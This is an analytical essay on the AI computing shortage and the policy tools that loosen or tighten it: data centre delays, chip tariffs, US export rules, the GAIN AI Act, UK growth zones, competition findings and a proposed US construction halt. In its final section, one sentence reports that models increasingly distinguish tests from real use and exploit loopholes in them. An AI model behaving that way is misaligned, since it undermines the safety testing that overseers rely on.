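Cloud revenue has grown quickly during the shortage, so the shortage has not stopped growth, though it may have delayed it. Amy Hood said Azure would have grown by more than 40%, rather than 39%, if it had received all the new GPUs, which gives one way to estimate the delay. Azure would have reached the same size about a week earlier at 40% growth, or about two months earlier at 50%. Her comparison covers only GPUs that Microsoft had and used elsewhere, so the delay from machines it could not get at all is additional.

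Anthropic's growth also shows that a shortage can do little to slow a company that can pay. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and it was expected to double its quarterly spending on computing to about $6 billion in the second quarter. No supplier of chips or buildings could have planned for growth that fast, so some of the shortage reflects how quickly use is growing.

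The capacity available to users has also grown faster than one would expect from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model can answer.

Total capacity can grow faster than ever in a year when many data centres open late. Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 to be late (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). If the late projects were of average size, 8–11 of the planned 16 gigawatts would still open that year. Developers brought nearly 6 gigawatts into service in 2025, which was itself a record (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

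SemiAnalysis disputes the scale of the delays. Over six months, its forecast of what the large cloud providers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for leased data centres by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells its data, so it has a reason to criticise rival counts. Those counts and its forecast could both be right if it had already allowed for late projects. Its stable forecast is better evidence about total supply than the rival counts are.

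There is less direct evidence that the shortage has delayed launches. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its most expensive plan because, according to Sam Altman, the company was out of GPUs. Subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan waited about a week. St. Amant and colleagues write that scarce hardware puts a "hard cap" on how many requests the world's AI systems can serve, but they don't name any products that were delayed.

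A shortage may affect which models developers release more than when they release them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, which was very expensive to run, soon after its release, although Bengio and colleagues note that it had improved as much as expected from its extra computing. When accelerators are scarce, a large model has to earn more to justify the machines it uses. The developer would offer a smaller model instead, so users would not see a delayed launch.

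### Slow adoption with plenty of capacity

Many organisations would adopt AI slowly even if chips were plentiful. Medical AI that performs as well as doctors in studies often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training, according to Bengio and colleagues. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to fit AI into their systems. By contrast, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years, even though they use the same scarce chips.

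A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that nine in ten had seen no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A shortage of computing probably does not explain most of those answers, since an ordinary firm can buy a chatbot subscription immediately.

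For office work, price and usefulness seem to hold back AI adoption more than supply does. Microsoft gives Copilot priority on its servers, so customers who want a paid seat can generally get one, yet only about 7% of business users had one by July 2026.

Higher computing prices could still put some firms off, but the effect depends on computing's share of a project's budget. If a hospital introducing AI spends 10% of its budget on computing and the rest on staff time, software and training, a 30% rise in computing prices adds 3% to the total. For a start-up that spends 70% of its budget on computing, the same rise adds 21%. A shortage is therefore much more likely to stop the start-up from building a new AI service than to stop the hospital from using one.

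## How governments loosen or tighten the constraint

In November 2026 the US government made it harder to sell advanced chips to buyers in five countries and agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth. Like most measures that work within a year, these decisions only changed who gets the existing supply. Measures that increase the supply are slower, because governments face the same lead times as companies for factories, power lines and data centres.

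| Instrument | What it changes | How soon | Main cost | Legal status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US permitting order | Sites, lines and pipelines that need federal approval | Months for a permit, years for capacity | Weaker environmental review | In force since July 2025 |
| US federal land | Sites | Two years or more | Public land, extra load on nearby grids | Energy Department chose four sites in July 2025 |
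| US chip tariff | Price of accelerators | Days | 25% of the value of the chips it covers | In force since January 2026, with US data centres exempt |
| US factory tax credit | Chips and memory | Two to five years | 35% of the investment | Open to plants that begin construction by the end of 2026 |
| US export controls | Who gets accelerators | Weeks to months | Lost foreign sales | New rules in force since January and November 2026 |
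| UK growth zones | Sites and power | Years | Discounts on electricity | Government policy, with several zones named |
| EU capacity plan | Sites and permits | Five to seven years | Mostly private investment | Plan of April 2025 that depends on a new law |
| Public computing programmes | Who gets accelerators | One to two years | Public money | Running in the US, the UK and the EU |
| National construction halt | Buildings | One to three years | Dearer and scarcer computing | US bill introduced but not passed |

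### Federal permits and federal land

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to exempt more large data centre projects from full environmental review and to offer them federal land. The order covers projects with more than 100 megawatts of new load or at least $500 million of committed spending. It also revoked an order by President Biden that had offered federal land to developers who matched their electricity use with clean power.

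The order speeds up only federal approvals. A campus on private land may need one to fill a wetland, but most of its other approvals come from state or local governments. If a two-year federal review runs alongside a seven-year wait for power in Virginia, abolishing the review saves no time. The order helps most where a power line or gas pipeline has to cross federal land. It also weakens checks on pollution and habitat damage, which could strengthen the local opposition that has already stopped some projects.

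The Energy Department chose sites on its own land in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina for data centres. The sites have space and security, and two of them once housed uranium enrichment plants that drew huge amounts of power. The department wanted the first data centres to operate by the end of 2027. At the usual pace of construction, any that builders have not started by December 2026 will probably miss that date.

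### Tariffs and factory subsidies

On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips. The duty does not apply to imports that help build the American technology supply chain, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). This exemption covers chips for US data centres. Hsiao (2026) calculated in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026. At the full rate, importers would have paid about $36 billion.

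Ending the exemption would raise the price of capacity without changing how many chips TSMC can make. A gigawatt site with $35 billion of Nvidia equipment would cost up to $8.75 billion more. Microsoft could pay that, but a neocloud that borrows to buy its machines might have to cancel the project. The tariff is meant to bring factories to the United States, but it could push data centres out of the country, because a provider could avoid the duty by putting the same machines in Canada.

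The US government was due to review the exemption by 1 July but had published nothing by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said he wants a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Separate tariffs on countries accused of overproduction exclude semiconductors and IT equipment (안, 2026, in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, 26 November).

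*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology industry's lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, estimates that applying the tariffs to data centres would cost about $180 billion a year. That is two and a half times what a 25% duty would have raised on imports at the pace of early 2026, so the estimate must be based on much larger imports, a higher rate or wider economic losses. It is safer to treat it as the industry's upper figure.

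Subsidies add supply, but slowly. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories. In 2025 Congress raised a tax credit for these factories from 25% to 35%, so it now pays $7 billion towards a $20 billion plant. To qualify, a company has to begin construction by the end of 2026. This deadline encourages companies to start quickly but doesn't shorten the work that follows. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A plant that begins construction this month to qualify for the credit will therefore do little to ease the shortage before about 2029, and could open when there is a surplus of chips.

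### Chips sold abroad

Exporting accelerators may leave domestic buyers short, depending on whether chips or power is the binding constraint. Suppose American providers have power for 100 more accelerators but can get only 80. Each chip exported then means one fewer running in America. If they instead have 100 chips and power for only 80, the other 20 would sit in storage, and exporting them would not reduce the computing capacity available to American users.

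The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, addressed limited chip supply in a rule of 15 January 2026. The rule lets officials approve licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where previously they presumed refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. The exporter must also certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States.

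These conditions may prove less strict in practice than on paper. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips come from the same family of TSMC processes and both need HBM, so making H200s for China can easily displace Blackwell production. But BIS judges delay after "taking into account normal lead times". Long waits become normal in a long shortage, so an exporter could certify that it has delayed nobody while American customers wait a year. The cap also seems to count past deliveries, so it is loosest for older chips that Americans have already bought in large numbers.

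Each shipment to China also needs testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States on the way, which makes them subject to the January tariff of 25% of their value.

A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. BIS (2026) described its aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. The law firm's briefing Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

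- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them.
- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips.
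- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, but buyers with American headquarters are excluded if the seller reports the sale.

The rule also formally cancels most of the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the terms may still change.

For the large American providers, the last of these terms is probably an advantage. Microsoft can keep sending accelerators to its Malaysian data centres, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. If officials refuse it, the chips go to someone else, quite possibly an American cloud. The burden falls on foreign neoclouds and on every operator that now has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the required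 checks include indirect ownership and control.

Days later the government moved in the opposite direction. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced a deal to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips to Qatar. Even $20 billion of chips would equip more than half a gigawatt of data centre capacity. The chips will come out of a supply that American providers say is too small, though the deal may serve American foreign policy, and a site in Qatar may have power sooner than one in Virginia.

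Congress may tighten the rules for China again. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither chamber had passed the package by then. BIS already refuses such sales by default, so the ban would free few chips for American buyers and would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that policy.

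### Priority for domestic buyers

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by senators from both parties, would give American buyers the first chance to buy advanced chips. A company that wanted to sell such chips to China or another country of concern would first have to offer them publicly to Americans for at least 15 business days. It would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and did not expect one in the next 12 months. Officials would have to refuse an export licence to any company that did not provide this certification.

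Nvidia replied that it would "never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world" and that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says we never deprive American customers*). The White House also opposed the bill. David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop it and warned that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued against the bill by citing White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, who had said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

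The evidence for a shortage was mixed at the time. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told investors that "everything is sold out", but Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that Nvidia later distinguished the supply of chips from the supply of rented machines. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* notes that the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill but the House did not. Congress left it out of the final law that December.

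Kratsios's forecast now looks wrong, since TSMC said within a year that packaging was limiting its customers' growth. The other objection, that a customer who is cut off will buy from a rival or help build one up, is stronger. But it matters less for the shortage, because a Chinese chipmaker that takes Nvidia's customers in China leaves more of Nvidia's output for everyone else.

The bill would also have worked differently in 2026 than its sponsors described. Almost every chipmaker now has a queue of American orders, so few could have signed the certificate, and the right of first refusal would have been close to a ban. The bill would not have affected the Qatar deal, because Qatar is not on the list of countries of concern. It also would not have helped small American firms much. It expressly gave officials no power to choose between American buyers, and it required a buyer to take material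 steps to complete its purchase within 15 business days, which is easier for Microsoft than for a university.

Huang has since accepted the principle behind the bill, though not the bill itself. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The January rule's cap already guarantees something like that larger share for each chip it covers.

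### Zones and public computers

In AI Growth Zones, the British government helps data centres get planning permission and grid connections. It has named zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Wales and Scotland. From April 2027 it plans to cut electricity prices in some of them, by up to £24 a megawatt-hour in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more electricity than the power lines south can carry. With the full discount, a site that uses 7 terawatt-hours a year would save about £170 million annually.

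The discount is offered in a sensible location, but creating a zone doesn't increase the supply of transformers. The government can move a project up the queue for a grid connection, but this delays another project unless engineers also build more lines.

The European Commission announced in April 2025 that it wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Its main tool is a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would simplify permits for efficient data centres. The European Parliament and national governments would both have to approve it. Tripling capacity in six years means growth of 20% a year, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 alone, so Europe could meet its target and still fall further behind in AI.

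Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal control of infrastructure from the practical ability to run and adapt it. A country can have full jurisdiction over a data centre and still depend on American chips, a foreign operator and a grid with no spare capacity. A national plan that counts buildings therefore measures legal control but gives little indication of whether the country can run and adapt them. Cruzes adds that training jobs are much harder to move than other work, so a region without enough power for them can't rely on better software alone.

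Public computing programmes give researchers capacity they could not afford to rent. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a national AI research resource in 2024. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators. The British government wants to increase its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes to raise €20 billion for them from public and private investors.

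These programmes are small compared with the companies'. Isambard-AI has about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But 5,000 accelerators can support a lot of academic work, including safety research that no cloud provider has a commercial reason to host. The programmes don't ease the general shortage, because a government that buys 100,000 chips takes them from the same suppliers as everyone else. The case for them is that the market allocates too little computing power to certain users, and this case gets stronger as the price of renting chips rises.

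### What competition authorities have found

After an investigation that ended in July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in the cloud market was not working well. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on rented computing and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It objected to fees for moving data out of a cloud and to Microsoft's terms for running its software on rival clouds. It recommended using new powers to consider binding rules for both companies.

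Rules of that kind would help less during a shortage. A customer who can leave AWS free of charge still can't move to Microsoft if Microsoft has closed the region the customer needs. The authority's concern applies more directly once supply improves, because customers who signed long contracts to secure scarce machines will find it hard to move.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They reported in January 2025 that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, and that the investors gained consultation rights and access to confidential technical and business information. The staff thought the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing and for the partners to switch clouds, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Britain's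 competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's deal with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. The US Justice Department has also opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, according to Johnson.

A shortage makes such partnerships more valuable to both sides. A developer that falls out with its investor can rent machines elsewhere when they are plentiful, but during a shortage the investor may have the only available capacity, even if the contract lets the developer use other providers. A provider that owns part of one developer also decides how long that developer's rivals wait for capacity, and neither investigation produced a way for outsiders to observe those decisions.

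### Data centres as a place to regulate

A gigawatt data centre is harder to copy or hide than software because it needs a grid connection, permits and tens of billions of dollars of equipment from a handful of suppliers. Five developers used roughly 40–50% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a rule that binds a few companies can cover much of the most advanced work.

Some laws already impose requirements based on the amount of computing involved. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required owners of computing clusters equal to about 100,000 H100s or more to report them to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 goes further in one respect, by making data centres and their suppliers accountable for who uses the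 machines.

The 760 accelerators in that rule would draw about 1.5 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each, little enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Analysts can count generators and cooling units in satellite images, as they did at IREN's Texas site, but the images cannot show whether a hall is training a model or serving a bank. To find out, officials need the provider's records or the right to inspect. Smuggling can defeat both records and inspections. Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to cooperate with inquiries into Megaspeed, a customer that press reports have linked to the diversion of chips to China.

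Because computing capacity is concentrated in a few firms, those firms already have the control over access that regulators want. Google puts its own AI laboratory first, Microsoft puts Copilot first, and a start-up that neither will supply may not be able to build its model. No public body reviews those choices. If governments ask cloud providers to vet customers for safety, the providers will have one more reason to refuse a competitor. This risk is manageable if the law limits what providers may ask, requires them to treat their own laboratories in the same way and lets refused customers appeal. Without these safeguards, regulating AI through access to computing could easily entrench the large cloud providers.

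### A national halt on construction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to halt construction of AI data centres across the United States. The halt would last until Congress passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). On 17 November, several House Democrats, including Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree, called on Congress to pass the bill.

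The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their position will be better then, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and McGovern is the senior Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. But the Trump administration wants more data centres, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

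The supporters make two different arguments, the first of which is about local harms. Pingree said that data centres raise energy prices, strain the grid and pollute air and water. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a letter that the campaign group asks people to send, claims that American AI could consume more water than 18.5 million households, or about one household in seven. That is hard to reconcile with Akinade and colleagues' estimate that data centres will account for about 1% of public water withdrawals in 2030, unless the group also counts water used by power stations. The claims about power bills have better support. But regulators could deal with many of these problems more directly by charging data centres for the lines, plants and pipes they need.

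The bill's wording reflects the other argument, that AI is dangerous and the public should be protected before companies build more of it. Under this argument, a halt serves as leverage because companies that now benefit from delay in Congress would want a law. The weakness is the condition for ending the halt. Almost any statute could claim to safeguard the public, and companies impatient to build would be as satisfied with a weak one as with a strong one.

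**Existing data centres would keep running if governments halted new construction.** If the law still allowed owners to replace a fifth of their accelerators each year with ones that do twice the work per watt, their computing capacity would grow by 20% in the first year. Software improvements would add more, as Microsoft's fourfold gain with Copilot suggests. But 20% is far below recent growth, and the halt would substantially affect training within two or three years.

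If Washington held back data centre construction at home, work would move abroad, because TSMC would still make chips and someone would install them. This would take time, since waits for power in Frankfurt and London are as long as in Virginia, but the Gulf and parts of Asia could build faster. Washington could slow the move by refusing export licences, because its rules cover chips made abroad with American technology. That would hold back allies as well as American companies, and China would have every reason to keep building.

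**A halt would benefit incumbents.** In the example used earlier, a provider with 100 units of computing could raise its price from $2 to $3 an hour before demand fell to match supply. A halt would let it do so without fear of new competitors, increasing its revenue by half on the same machines. Developers with long contracts would keep their capacity, but new ones would find little to rent. A tax on the extra profits or a reserved share for small users could offset some of these effects, but supporters included neither in the case they made in November.

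None of these objections shows that a halt would fail to slow AI. The objection about other countries is the most serious for anyone concerned about safety, because if it is right, a halt would change who creates the danger without reducing it. An agreement with China and the main chip-producing countries would answer most of this objection, but a national law alone would not.

### Whether a shortage can do the work of a safety policy

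Some people who worry about AI may welcome delays in delivering electrical transformers and shortages of memory chips. If computing grows more slowly, AI capability probably will too, which gives institutions longer to prepare. That time is valuable because governments face a dilemma, described by Bengio and colleagues. If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

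A shortage limits the amount of computing, whatever it is used for. A missing switchboard delays a hospital's diagnostic tool as readily as a model that can help plan cyberattacks. The resulting rationing is worse for safety than random allocation, because the largest developers get machines first and the outside researchers who test their models are among those with the least bargaining power.

Extra time will also improve safety tests only if researchers have the staff, access and accelerators to work on them. According to Bengio and colleagues, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but most such efforts were voluntary.

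A safety policy would have to apply to the models themselves. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on safety would depend on whether the federal rules were stronger than the state laws they replaced. The main advantage of a power to block models, compared with relying on scarce chips, is that it applies equally when chips are plentiful.

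A shortage can also end suddenly. While machines are scarce, researchers keep finding better methods and developers keep signing contracts for future capacity. If several delayed campuses open within a few months, companies could apply two years of improved methods to far more computing at once, and capability could jump more than it would have under steady growth.
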